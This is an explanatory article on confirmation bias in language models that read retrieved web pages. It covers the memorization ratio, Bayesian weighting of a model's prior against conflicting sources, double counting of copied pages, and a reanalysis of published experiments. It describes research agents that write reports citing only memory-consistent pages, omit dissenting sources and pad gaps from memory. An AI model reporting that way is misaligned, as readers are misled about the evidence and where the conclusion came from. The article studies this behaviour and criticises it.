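# Confirmation bias toward memory-consistent pages when language models read many sources

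## Model memory, retrieved pages and the stages of a research run

Large language models now answer many questions by searching the web, reading some of what they find and writing a summary with citations. A model working this way has two sources of information, its training and the pages it retrieves. The two can disagree, and the pages can disagree with one another. Confirmation bias toward memory-consistent pages is the tendency, when this happens, to favour pages that match the answer the model would have given without reading anything.

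Suppose a user asks why the fish in a certain lake have disappeared. Without a search tool, the model would answer "overfishing". Its search returns five pages. One gives overfishing as the cause, and the other four give fertiliser runoff from nearby farms. The model then writes three pages on overfishing, covering quotas and catches, and cites the one source that supports this account. It gives runoff half a sentence or leaves it out. The citation is accurate, so a reader who checks it will find no error and won't learn from the text that four of the five sources gave a different cause.

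The model may still be right, because the four authors may all have copied one mistaken press release and the training data may have included better studies. But a reader who does not know that the pages contradicted the model's answer cannot judge whether it is right.

### Parametric memory and the closed-book question

Parametric memory is what a model can state from its trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) distinguish it from contextual knowledge, the text a model is given when it answers. The weights stay fixed after training, so what the model remembers can become outdated. In the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) name this as one of two main causes of conflict between memory and documents. The other is misinformation, false material that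 someone has put on the web or into the conversation. A conflict alone doesn't show which side is wrong, because the memory may be outdated or the page may be false.

Researchers test what a model learned in training by asking it the question with no documents and no search, which gives its closed-book answer. *DisentQA* (2022) traces the method to fill-in-the-blank tests of factual recall and to question-answering models trained to work without any text to consult. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also asked for supporting background. Asked who is chief scientist of Google DeepMind, for instance, a model would reply "Demis Hassabis" and describe his role in founding the company. The researchers discarded questions to which a model replied that it did not know, but kept wrong answers, because those also come from the model's weights.

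One closed-book answer is weak evidence of a settled belief, because the same model can answer differently when a question is reworded. Xu and colleagues describe this as a conflict within the model's memory. To check that an answer was stable, Xie and colleagues showed each model the background passage it had written, asked again, and dropped the question if the answer changed. Here, a language model's "belief" means an answer that is stable in roughly this sense, with no claim about an inner life.

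In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds documents, software adds their text to the model's input alongside the question, and the model generates an answer from both. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so the answer learned in training remains available in them, and they also process the retrieved page.

### One page against memory, and pages against each other

Xu and colleagues distinguish context-memory conflict, in which a document contradicts what the model has learned, from inter-context conflict, in which documents contradict each other. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) makes the same distinction, calling the two types "parametric v.s. contextual" and "contextual v.s. contextual". A preference among sources can arise only in the second type, where the model has conflicting documents to choose between.

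For example, Longpre and colleagues took a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. A model given only the altered passage can follow it and answer "Taiwan". If the model answers "Germany" instead, anyone who compares the answer with the passage can see that the answer came from somewhere else.

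If the model is given both the original passage and the altered one, it can again answer "Germany", and this time it can cite a document. Its memory and its answer are the same as before, but the answer now appears to come from reading. A model can choose a source that supports what it would have stated anyway only when the pages conflict. This is the usual situation on the web, where a search on a disputed question returns several pages that disagree.

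A memory-consistent page is a retrieved document that supports the model's closed-book answer, and a dissenting page supports a different answer. These labels depend on the model, so researchers have to label the pages again for every model they test. For example, a page that supports the answer "runoff" is memory-consistent for a model that would have answered "runoff" but dissenting for one that would have answered "overfishing". Counter-memory is a passage that experimenters write, or have a model write, to contradict a closed-book answer.

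### The memorization ratio

Longpre and colleagues introduced the measure that much of the later work uses. Take a set of questions on which the documents contain an answer that differs from the model's own. Let f_m be the number of times the model repeats its closed-book answer and f_c the number of times it gives the contrary answer from the documents. The memorization ratio is then

f_m / (f_m + f_c)

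Suppose a model answers 100 such questions, repeating its closed-book answer 45 times, switching to the contrary answer 15 times and picking "uncertain" 40 times. The ratio leaves out the uncertain replies, so it is 45 / (45 + 15), or 75%. A second model that repeats its answer 72 times, switches 24 times and picks "uncertain" 4 times also scores 75%, although it gives a definite answer far more often. The ratio should therefore be reported with the share of uncertain replies. The formula used by Longpre and colleagues similarly leaves out replies that matched neither answer.

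*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) applies the ratio to one question at a time, varying only the passages. It notes that a ratio near zero may also mean that the model never knew the original answer, and so had no belief to give up. Longpre and colleagues guarded against this by counting only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage.

The ratio also doesn't reflect whether the answers are true. If the closed-book answers are right and the contrary pages are false, a high value is desirable. The ratio requires a single choice per question, too. Xie and colleagues turned their questions into multiple choice because a free-text reply can contain both answers. A long report can do the same, with ten paragraphs on overfishing and one sentence on runoff, and counting chosen answers doesn't measure that proportion.

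### The psychological concept

The term "confirmation bias" comes from research on human reasoning. Nickerson (1998), in the widely used review *Confirmation Bias*, defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". He describes it as mostly unwitting, unlike the work of an attorney, who builds a one-sided case on purpose, and he allows that it can occur in people who have no stake in the result. Xie and colleagues apply the term to language models reading mixed evidence. Because the term doesn't imply a motive, researchers can ask whether a model uses evidence selectively without having to show that it has a motive to be right.

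In a system that writes reports, confirmation bias can affect how it seeks, weighs and reports evidence. The standard illustration of selective seeking is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The experimenter tells the participant that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and asks for other triples to test. Someone who suspects "successive even numbers" may try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and gets a yes each time. The real rule is any three increasing numbers, and only a triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 3-5-7, could reveal the mistake. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the puzzle for language models, includes a caution from later psychologists that testing examples that fit one's guess is not always a bias. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, an example that fits the guess can get a no, showing that the guess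 is wrong. By the same reasoning, a search for "overfishing" plus the lake's name is a fair test if it could turn up catch records that rule overfishing out.

Selective weighing begins after the evidence has been found. Nickerson describes people as less receptive to evidence against their view and more likely to discredit it or explain it away, though not necessarily to ignore it. His definition does not include selective reporting, the third part. The closest concept in his review is "my-side bias", the tendency to recall or produce reasons for one's own side of a controversy and not for the other. Extending the definition to reporting is reasonable for a research agent because its readers see only the report. However, a model could seek and weigh evidence evenly and still leave out the losing side because it was asked to be brief.

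### Trained beliefs and hypotheses from the user

A prior answer can also come from the person asking. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of documents about invented people and events. In one condition, they added "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure" to the question. Because Corvane is invented, the models had no trained belief about her, and the hypothesis came only from the user.

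Xiao and Yu acknowledge at least three possible explanations if a model then settles on Corvane. It may have handled the evidence with a confirmation bias. It may have treated the user as someone who probably knows something, which is often sensible. Or it may have been sycophantic, telling the user what they seemed to want to hear. In another condition, the model stated its own hypothesis before searching. This removes the user's opinion, but because the names are fictional, the hypothesis is a guess and again not a memory.

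Ordinary questions mix these influences. The question "Why has overfishing emptied the lake?" already contains a hypothesis. If the model's closed-book answer is also overfishing, a reader of the finished report can't tell whether memory or deference produced the slant. To test the effect of trained belief alone, researchers need to ask a neutral question and collect the closed-book answer in a separate session, so that the model doesn't see its earlier answer when it starts to read.

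### From query to citation

A simple retrieval system searches once and answers from the results, while a deep research agent searches and opens pages over many steps and then writes a long cited report. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, retrieves, reads, updates and synthesizes. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models the agent's tool use as three actions: searching, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets; fetching, which returns the content of one page; and stopping.

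A page is surfaced when it appears in the search results, opened when the agent fetches it in full, and cited when the report names it. A page that contradicts the model's memory can drop out at any of these stages. Commercial systems separate some of them. For example, OpenAI's *Web search* documentation lists searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions, and the finished answer includes the cited addresses as annotations.

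Memory can affect a research run before the first search. Zhang and colleagues define planning as turning the user's question and prior knowledge into a list of sub-goals. An agent that would have answered "overfishing" from memory may plan to look up catch quotas, fleet sizes and enforcement, and write its queries accordingly. None of those queries includes the word "fertiliser", so the agent misses the runoff pages that a neutral query would have found.

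Even a neutral query can miss relevant pages, because search tools return only the top few results. If a tool returns ten results and a runoff page ranks twelfth, the search engine has excluded that page for reasons unrelated to the model's memory.

The agent chooses which search results to open based on little more than titles and snippets. Xiao and Yu point out that a snippet can reveal which side a page supports. The agent may skip a runoff page for that reason, or it may take the disagreement into account from the snippet alone. Yu and colleagues call heavy reliance on snippets "surface-level skimming". The agent may also fail to open a page because the link is dead or the site blocks automated visitors.

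These choices influence one another. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early supporting document can lead an agent to issue similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it finds counterevidence. This can happen even when the agent has no prior belief about the lake, if the overfishing page comes up first, so a one-sided set of opened pages is not by itself evidence that memory influenced the search.

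Even if the agent opens a runoff page, it can still dismiss the page as an outlier or hold it to a stricter standard than the overfishing page. Yu and colleagues use the term "observation neglect" for when an agent retrieves relevant information but doesn't use it, and "contradiction neglect and sourcing bias" for when it leaves a conflict between sources unresolved and relies on whichever source it saw early or found most prominent.

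More evidence is lost in drafting. An outline with headings on quotas, fleets and enforcement has no natural place for farm runoff, and whatever does not fit the outline is cut to meet the length limit. Memory can also add material. Yu and colleagues note that when the retrieved evidence is thin, an agent may fill gaps in a report from parametric knowledge, so the report gains paragraphs on overfishing that no page supports. Finally, at the citation stage, a report can cite a dissenting page but omit its argument, for example by citing a runoff page only for the lake's surface area.

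To measure such losses, an evaluator needs to know what the agent could have used. Xiao and colleagues fix the pool of documents available for a question in advance and give each document a score between −1 and 1 for which side it supports and how strongly. If the overfishing page scores 1 and each of the four runoff pages scores −1, the pool average is (1 − 4) / 5, or −0.6. An agent that opens the overfishing page and one runoff page reads evidence averaging 0. An agent that opens only the overfishing page reads evidence averaging 1, and can still write a report that is faithful to everything it read. The pool average counts every page equally unless the evaluator chooses other weights. It is a benchmark for that set of documents, and Xiao and colleagues do not present it as the truth about the question.

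Researchers can tell that a run was one-sided from the pool average and the log of opened pages. They also need the model's closed-book answer to trace the one-sidedness to memory, and a record of which opened pages the report left out to trace it into the report. Few studies collect both the closed-book answer and the record of omitted pages, so most of the evidence on what reports omit is only indirect evidence about the role of memory.

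## How much weight a prior belief deserves

A researcher can use the closed-book answer and a log of opened pages to show that an agent favoured pages that matched its memory. This preference is a bias only if it gives the memory more weight than it deserves. Someone who knows a lake well should not read five pages about it as if they knew nothing, and the same goes for a model whose training covered the subject. A researcher can calculate how much weight the memory deserves with Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence.

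### A worked example

Suppose the lake question has only two possible answers, A (overfishing) and B (runoff). The model's closed-book answer is A, and its closed-book answers to questions of this kind are right 80% of the time, so the prior probability of A is 0.8. The model then reads three pages, one supporting A and two supporting B. Each page gives the right answer with probability 0.7, and its errors are independent of those in the other pages and in the model's memory.

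The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of A divided by the probability of B. The starting odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4. A page supporting A turns up with probability 0.7 if A is true and 0.3 if B is true, so it multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3. Each page supporting B multiplies them by 0.3/0.7. The page for A cancels one of the pages for B, which leaves

4 × (0.3/0.7) = 1.71

Odds of 1.71 correspond to a probability of 1.71/2.71, or 0.63. The model should still answer "overfishing", although two of the three pages contradict that answer. A model with no relevant knowledge would start at 0.5, end at 0.30 after the same three pages, and answer "runoff".

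Keeping a remembered answer against a majority of pages can therefore be right, and a more accurate memory justifies holding out against a larger majority. With pages of this quality, a prior of 0.8 justifies keeping the answer when the dissenting pages outnumber the others by one, but not by two. A prior of 0.9 is enough for a margin of two, and 0.95 for a margin of three. If four independent pages give runoff and one gives overfishing, the model is justified in keeping its answer only if its memory is right more than about 93% of the time. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) calls someone with such a firm prior a "tenacious Bayesian", who changes their mind slowly but still reasons correctly.

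For the same reason, a high memorization ratio does not establish bias. On questions with a prior of 0.8 and this split of pages, a model that always picks the more probable answer will have a memorization ratio of 100%, and no other policy will be right more often.

### Accuracy, confidence and fixed rules

The 0.8 in the example is a measured accuracy, and a model's stated confidence may be a poor substitute for it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models a biological hypothesis and up to 16 experimental results, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their probabilities were so badly scaled that they did no better on a standard measure of error than always answering 50%. Accuracy also varies with the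 subject. On one set of knowledge-graph questions, a recent Qwen model's closed-book answers were right about half the time, so a prior near 0.5 would be appropriate there, however sure the model sounded.

Many retrieval systems skip the calculation and apply a fixed rule, such as "follow the page" or "trust the memory". In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) explain why no fixed rule works everywhere. They score a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. Always following the pages scores 0.8 on average if they are right 90% of the time, but −0.4 if they are right 30% of the time. Always trusting a memory that is right 80% of the time scores 0.6 either way. A system that knows how reliable its pages are can switch between the two rules and never do worse on average than either.

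Pham and Tran kept each question fixed and changed only the retrieved context. With the Qwen model, methods that followed the context scored between 64 and 72 out of 100 when the context was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. One existing method gives the context more weight the more it changes the model's output. But when the context was wrong, this change was about as large on questions the model could answer correctly unaided as on questions it could not, so its size didn't show whether the model's own answer was right.

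A model can also err by giving its memory too little weight. In May 2024 a search engine advised users to put glue in pizza sauce, faithfully repeating a joke from a forum page it had retrieved. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) uses the term "situated faithfulness" for the alternative, in which a model weighs its confidence in its own knowledge against its confidence in the page.

Kawada and Kellis (2026) express the standard as a number in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They raise the prior odds to a power, called the prior weight, before multiplying by the evidence. A correct reader has a weight of exactly 1. In the lake example, a weight of 2 counts the memory twice and gives odds of 4² × (0.3/0.7) for overfishing, which is a probability of 0.87. A weight of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.43, so the model drops an answer it should have kept.

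On arithmetic problems with a suggested answer, Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine open-weight models, so all nine gave their prior too little weight. Yet the same models were much more likely to accept suggestions they already favoured. For example, Gemma 4 31B adopted the suggested answer on 65% of trials when it was the model's own most common wrong answer, and on 6% when it was a comparable wrong answer. These findings are compatible because a suggestion that starts with more support will usually end with more, even if the model undervalues its prior. Accepting evidence more often when it agrees with the prior therefore does not prove bias. However, these trials offered one suggestion at a time, and the models did not have to choose between conflicting pages.

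### Pages that share an origin with the memory

The worked example assumed that the page for A was independent of the model's memory. Suppose instead that it merely repeats the text from which the model learned A. The prior of 0.8 already includes whatever that text was worth, so the page adds nothing and its factor drops out:

4 × (0.3/0.7)² = 0.73

The probability of A is now 0.42, and the model should answer "runoff". If it treats the copy as a fresh source, it will calculate 0.63 and keep the wrong answer, with a citation to support it. This double counting has the same effect as giving the prior a weight of about 1.6.

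Copying on the other side matters just as much. If both runoff pages reprint one press release, they count as one page, which cancels the independent page for A and leaves the probability at 0.8. If the model trained on all three pages and still learned A, an ideal prior would already account for them. Page counts are a poor guide until one knows how many separate origins the pages have and which of those origins were in the training data.

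Copied news articles are common. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used a duplicate detector to link 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy at another outlet. They regard this as a lower bound because many copies matched articles outside the sample. In a labelled subset, most of the links came from news agencies or from papers with the same owner. Copies can also be hard to recognise. When the researchers had three language models each reword 200 articles, the detector linked none of the rewrites to their originals. Overlap with training data is even harder to establish because most developers do not publish that data.

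A text that repeats a model's training data can still help, because models recall their training imperfectly. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that, for models of 728 million to 3 billion parameters, retrieving documents from the model's own training data gave 72% to 92% of the median gain from retrieving unseen ones. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) likewise found that retrieval from the training dataset improved answers. So a model can reasonably use a copy to correct a faulty memory. But when the model already gives the answer reliably, the copy mainly confirms that the model remembered the text correctly, which is not evidence that the text was right.

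### Double counting measured against exact answers

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested whether current models avoid this error when they have all the information they need. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each gave three reports. Each report was right with probability 0.65. They varied the correlation between the errors of one source's reports from 0, where the three were independent, to 1, where they always agreed and the second and third added nothing. The prompt stated the prior, the reliabilities, the correlation and the source of every report, so each of the 2,976 problems had an exact answer.

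Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability on all but one or two of the problems. When all three reports of a source agreed and were fully dependent, they were worth one independent report, but Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of almost three. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave them weights of about 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna instead leaned too far towards the prior, returning the stated prior unchanged in more than half of its answers. Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, while Opus and Sol reasoned at low effort, so the settings may explain the gap as much as the models do.

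Shao and colleagues also tried a common remedy, an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. The table gives the results for Haiku. The last column is the change in the average squared distance from the exact probability, so a positive number means the instruction made the answers worse.

| Correlation within a source | Exact weight of three agreeing reports | Weight in Haiku 5.5's answers | Change in error with the count-once instruction |
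|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | +0.030 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | +0.007 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | −0.010 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | −0.030 |

The instruction to "count each source once" helped Haiku when the reports were close to copies but hurt when they were mostly independent, because following it then meant discarding good evidence. Opus and Sol followed it perfectly, which raised their error by 0.044 with independent reports, since their answers had been almost exact without it. The instruction is sound advice for verbatim copies but a poor general rule.

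The experiment shows that the strongest models can combine dependent evidence correctly once someone has described the dependence. It doesn't test the lake case, because the prior was a number in the prompt rather than a belief from training, and the prompt labelled every shared source, which web pages seldom do. In an exploratory run, the researchers replaced the correlation with a verbal description and withheld two related figures. Opus and Sol then matched the exact answer on 319 and 435 of 998 problems, down from all 998. Much of that drop was unavoidable because the exact answer can't be calculated without the missing numbers, but this setup is closer to the position of a model reading search results.

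### Three tests of bias

The accuracy test is whether a model gives its memory more weight than the memory's accuracy justifies. To apply it, one needs the model's closed-book accuracy on similar questions, the accuracy of the pages, and a rough estimate of how much their origins overlap. A first approximation is to count errors in both directions. In *ClashEval* (2024), GPT-4o kept its own answer in 4% of the cases where only the document was right, and adopted the document's answer in 61% of the cases where only its own was right. On those questions, GPT-4o deferred too much to the documents, which is the reverse of confirmation bias.

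The equal-treatment test is whether a model responds equally to equally good evidence for and against its belief. A model can fail it even if its prior is accurate. *Conservative Updating* (2021), a work of decision theory, defines confirmation bias in these terms, as giving a prior more weight when news contradicts it than when news supports it. In the worked example, a single page for A should raise the probability from 0.8 to 0.90, and a single page for B should lower it to 0.63. The drop is larger than the rise, but the odds change by the same factor, so the comparison has to use odds or their logarithm. Igoe and colleagues do this by measuring how far each new result shifts the log-odds of a model's stated belief.

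Another check is to average the updated belief over what the next page might say. With a prior of 0.8 for A, the next page will support A with probability 0.62, raising the belief in A to 0.90, or support B with probability 0.38, lowering it to 0.63. The average is 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.63, or about 0.8, so a fair reader can't expect to become more confident just by reading on. If the model accepts pages for A and ignores pages for B, the average is 0.86, so it can expect to become more confident before it reads the page. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) defines several biases as departures from this balance, and calls the kind that reinforces whatever the prior favours "confirmatory updating".

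It is harder to judge whether a model is right to trust some pages more than others. Suppose that half of all sites are right 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, so that an unknown site has a 70% chance of being right. After one page, a reader who reasons correctly and starts with a prior of 0.8 for A should think a site that supports A has a 60% chance of being good, and a site that supports B only 34%. So a model may reasonably call the dissenting site less reliable. But it should not discount that first page's evidence about the lake again, because the factor of 0.3/0.7 already allows for the chance that the site is bad. *Mathematical models of confirmation bias* (2022) makes a related distinction. It treats the bias as undue discounting of contrary observations and accepts that some discounting is rational.

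A report fails the disclosure test if it leaves out substantial dissent without telling the reader. Because the test applies to the text, a report can fail even if the model weighed everything correctly and reached the right conclusion. In the worked example, the right conclusion is "overfishing" at 0.63, which leaves runoff more than a one-in-three chance. A report that mentions only overfishing suggests near certainty, but a council deciding whether to restrict fishing or fertiliser needs to know that figure, or at least that the matter is open.

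Omitting pages also misrepresents where the conclusion came from. The three pages alone favour runoff, giving overfishing a probability of 0.30, and the model concludes "overfishing" only because of its memory. A report that cites only the overfishing page makes the conclusion seem to come from what the model read. A reader with good reason to distrust the model's memory on lakes would need to know about the other two pages to start from 0.5 and conclude "runoff".

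A report can pass the disclosure test without giving both sides equal space. One sentence stating that two of the three pages blamed runoff, with the reason for preferring overfishing, would be enough. A page no more reliable than a coin toss can be left out because it carries no evidence. A report can also disclose dissent and still give a firm answer. Pham and Tran's system states what the context supports and what the model's own knowledge supports, then gives one of them as its answer or abstains. To find where dissent disappears in multi-agent systems, *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) traces conflicting facts through four stages: the sources read, the reading agents' reports, the evidence that reaches the lead agent, and the final report.

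## Experiments with passages written from the model's own memory

The claim that language models favour pages matching their memory comes largely from experiments that Xie and colleagues posted in May 2023 and presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tested early versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, along with five models with publicly downloadable weights: Qwen-7B, Llama2-7B, Llama2-70B, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-33B (7B means 7 billion weights). All eight are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to current systems.

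Earlier studies had disagreed. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) contrasts Longpre and colleagues, whose models often ignored a contradicting passage, with several studies in which models mostly followed the documents. Xie and colleagues produced both behaviours in the same models by changing what they gave the models to read.

### Building the two sides

The questions came from two existing collections. PopQA has about 14,000 questions about single facts, such as who produced a film or where someone was born. StrategyQA has true-or-false questions that require several facts, such as whether an NBA game could fit within the Six-Day War.

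Each model first answered a question from memory and wrote a background passage to support its answer. The researchers later used this passage as the memory-consistent page. For example, when asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, ChatGPT answered Martin Ransohoff and described his career. The researchers then chose a rival answer. For PopQA, they used the correct answer if the model's was wrong, and another entity of the same type if the model's was right. For StrategyQA, they reversed true and false.

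ChatGPT wrote the counter-memory for all eight models after being told to make up realistic evidence for the rival answer. For a question about who produced *The Cardinal*, it correctly named Otto Preminger. For a question about the capital of the Kingdom of France, it wrongly named Néma and cited an official government website. Because the counter-memory was true on some questions and false on others, a model could not do well by always trusting it or always rejecting it.

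An automatic classifier, which was right on 99% of 200 hand-labelled examples, checked that each passage supported its answer. The stability check, in which each model reread its own passage, removed 0.7% to 16.6% of questions, depending on the model and the collection. The final sets for GPT-4 contained 9,544 of the 14,267 PopQA questions and 1,356 of the 2,290 StrategyQA questions. Only 3,787 PopQA questions remained for Vicuna-33B, and only 500 StrategyQA questions for PaLM2.

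Because each model answered a different set of questions, small differences between models may come from the questions. The filtering also favours memory, because it keeps only questions where the model stands by its original answer after reading the memory-consistent passage alone, and there is no matching check for the counter-memory. This effect should be greatest for Vicuna-33B, which changed its answer after reading the memory-consistent passage on 16.6% of PopQA questions, and small for GPT-4, which did so on 3.9%.

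### Opposing passages alone

Xie and colleagues first gave each model only one passage, which contradicted the answer it gave from memory. When they made this passage by swapping a name in the model's own text, as Longpre and colleagues had done, models often kept their original answers. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." after reading an altered passage that called London the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there. The researchers suggest that details left over from the original text, such as the monument, reveal the edit.

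When ChatGPT wrote the opposing passage from scratch, the same models mostly followed it. The researchers read 50 of the cases where the models still did not follow it and attributed 34 to ambiguity, to common knowledge that is hard to override, or to questions that suggested their own answer. For example, one passage had to argue that snow is black, and another that EuroBasket 1953 was a cycling event.

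The paper shows the results for a single opposing passage in a bar chart without exact figures, but it gives numbers for the similar case of two opposing passages and no supporting one. In that case, GPT-4's memorization ratio on PopQA was 8.9%, and the other seven models scored between 1.7% and 15.8%. Newer models follow opposing text at least as readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed a single contradicting document between 97.6% and 99.1% of the time.

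### Passages on both sides

When Xie and colleagues added one memory-consistent passage to the two opposing ones, GPT-4's ratio on PopQA rose from 8.9% to 50.3%. The ratio was 65.4% with one passage on each side and 91.0% with two memory-consistent passages and one opposing passage. The researchers concluded that the models had a strong confirmation bias.

ChatGPT's ratio rose from 3.7% with two opposing passages to 43.0% with one passage on each side, but this rise alone does not show confirmation bias. Any reader who responds to evidence will give an answer more often once a page supports it. Someone who knows nothing about the lake will answer "runoff" after reading two pages that blame runoff. If they then read a third page that blames overfishing, they will sometimes answer "overfishing", although they had no prior belief about the cause. Even at 43.0%, ChatGPT chose the opposing passage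 more often than its own.

Each model had written the supporting passage itself, so a model that recognised it as a copy of its memory should not have been swayed by it at all. But nobody told the models where the passages came from, so they could reasonably have taken the text for a new source.

A fairer test compares two situations that mirror each other. In one, two of three passages support the memory. In the other, two of three oppose it. A model that only counts passages will follow the majority equally often in both. If M is the memorization ratio in percent, the difference between the two rates is

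M(2 of 3) + M(1 of 3) − 100

This index is 0 for a model with no preference, positive for one that favours its memory and negative for one that favours passages contradicting its memory. GPT-4 followed the majority 91.0% of the time when the majority agreed with its memory and 49.7% of the time when it did not, so its index is 41.3. The index is calculated here from ratios published by Xie and colleagues, who do not report it themselves. The table gives the PopQA figures. Each heading lists the number of passages supporting memory first.

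| Model | 1 against 1 | 2 against 2 | 1 against 2 | 2 against 1 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 50.3 | 91.0 | +41.3 |
| Vicuna-33B | 51.7 | 75.7 | 49.5 | 87.7 | +37.2 |
| Llama2-7B | 58.4 | 65.1 | 34.6 | 83.7 | +18.3 |
| ChatGPT | 43.0 | 63.3 | 30.0 | 86.2 | +16.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 52.3 | 63.0 | 32.5 | 80.4 | +12.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 45.9 | 56.2 | 29.5 | 74.6 | +4.1 |
| Llama2-70B | 58.4 | 62.9 | 21.6 | 72.9 | −5.5 |
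| PaLM2 | 56.8 | 53.9 | 15.8 | 69.9 | −14.3 |

GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B each gave one passage that supported its memory about as much weight as two that contradicted it. Llama2-7B, ChatGPT and Qwen-7B also favored passages that agreed with their memory, but they usually followed the majority when most passages contradicted it. The other three models showed no clear preference on this measure.

The PaLM2 figure is doubtful. PaLM2's ratio is 15.8% with one passage supporting memory and two against it, the same as with two against and none supporting it. Either the supporting passage had no effect on PaLM2, unlike on every other model, or the number is a misprint. If the true value were above 30.1%, PaLM2's index would be positive.

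Small index values mean little. Xie and colleagues report GPT-4's result for one passage on each side as 65.4% in one place and 61.9% in another. With more than 9,000 questions, the random choice of questions would rarely produce a gap that large, so results evidently varied by a few points between runs. Variation of that size is enough to explain Vicuna-7B's index of 4.1.

With two passages on each side, all eight models chose the memory answer more than half the time, including Llama2-70B and PaLM2. Seven of the eight also had a higher ratio than with one passage on each side, which Xie and colleagues interpret as a bias that grows with the amount of supporting text. However, the added passages were of a different kind. For each question, the researchers added a human-written text that supported the true answer, usually from Wikipedia on PopQA, and generated another to balance the sides.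 The human-written text therefore supported the memory answer only when the model had been right.

### Whether the preference was justified

When all the passages were on one side, the models were told to answer based on the given information "and your knowledge", but the prompt for conflicting passages left those three words out. The models kept their remembered answers more often when the passages conflicted, even though that prompt did not invite them to use memory. An index of 0 is also a reasonable target for this task, since the models were told to go by the passages.

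Llama2-7B relied on its memory more than that memory's accuracy justified. Without documents, it correctly answered 24.1% of the 14,267 PopQA questions, or about 3,440. Even if all of these survived the filters, its memory was right on at most 43% of the 8,027 questions in its final set. On the rest, the counter-memory supported the correct answer. Yet when given one passage on each side, Llama2-7B chose the answer from its memory 58.4% of the time.

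The same calculation does not establish how much of GPT-4's preference was an error. GPT-4 answered 50.8% of the questions correctly, so its memory could have been right on as many as 76% of its final set if the filters had removed mostly wrong answers. The actual share is unknown because Xie and colleagues do not report how many questions in each final set the model had answered correctly.

### Bare answers in place of passages

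ChatGPT's figure of 43.0% with one passage on each side shows no preference for memory, but a further experiment complicates this finding. Xie and colleagues replaced one of the two passages with a statement of its answer, without explanation, and left the other intact.

With both passages intact, ChatGPT gave the memory answer on 42.7% of PopQA questions and the rival answer on 56.7%. When the researchers cut the passage supporting the rival answer down to the answer alone, ChatGPT gave that answer only 18.8% of the time. When they cut the memory-consistent passage instead, the share of memory answers barely changed, at 43.9%. ChatGPT therefore relied on a supporting argument much more when an answer contradicted its memory.

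An even-handed reader would penalise a missing explanation equally on both sides, but ChatGPT does not. Its behaviour is partly sensible, because the explanation it wrote itself contained only what it already remembered, so removing that explanation should make no difference. The experiment shows that memory can substitute for evidence that a page lacks. On the lake question, a model like this might accept a page that merely asserts overfishing while expecting measurements from a page that blames runoff.

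Xie and colleagues also tested the effect of unrelated passages on ChatGPT and Llama2-7B. Given only one irrelevant passage, Llama2-7B gave its remembered answer on 6.3% of questions and an answer taken from the irrelevant text on 92.4%. When it also received one passage supporting its remembered answer and one supporting a rival answer, it favoured the remembered answer by 63.5% to 33.6%. Its memory had much more influence when a passage supported it. With all three kinds of passage, ChatGPT again slightly favoured the rival answer, by 49.7% to 46.7%.

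### Popularity, order and format

PopQA records the monthly Wikipedia page views for each question's subject. Xie and colleagues used this count to measure popularity and found that the models held to their memory more often on popular subjects. GPT-4's ratio reached about 80% for the most popular questions. The researchers suggest that models form firmer beliefs about subjects that appeared more often in their training data. These beliefs may also be more accurate, which would justify part of the increase.

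The order of the passages had a much larger effect on some models. The table gives the PopQA memorization ratio with one passage on each side.

| Model | Memory passage first | Opposing passage first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.7 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| PaLM2 | 38.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama2-7B | 33.3 | 82.8 |

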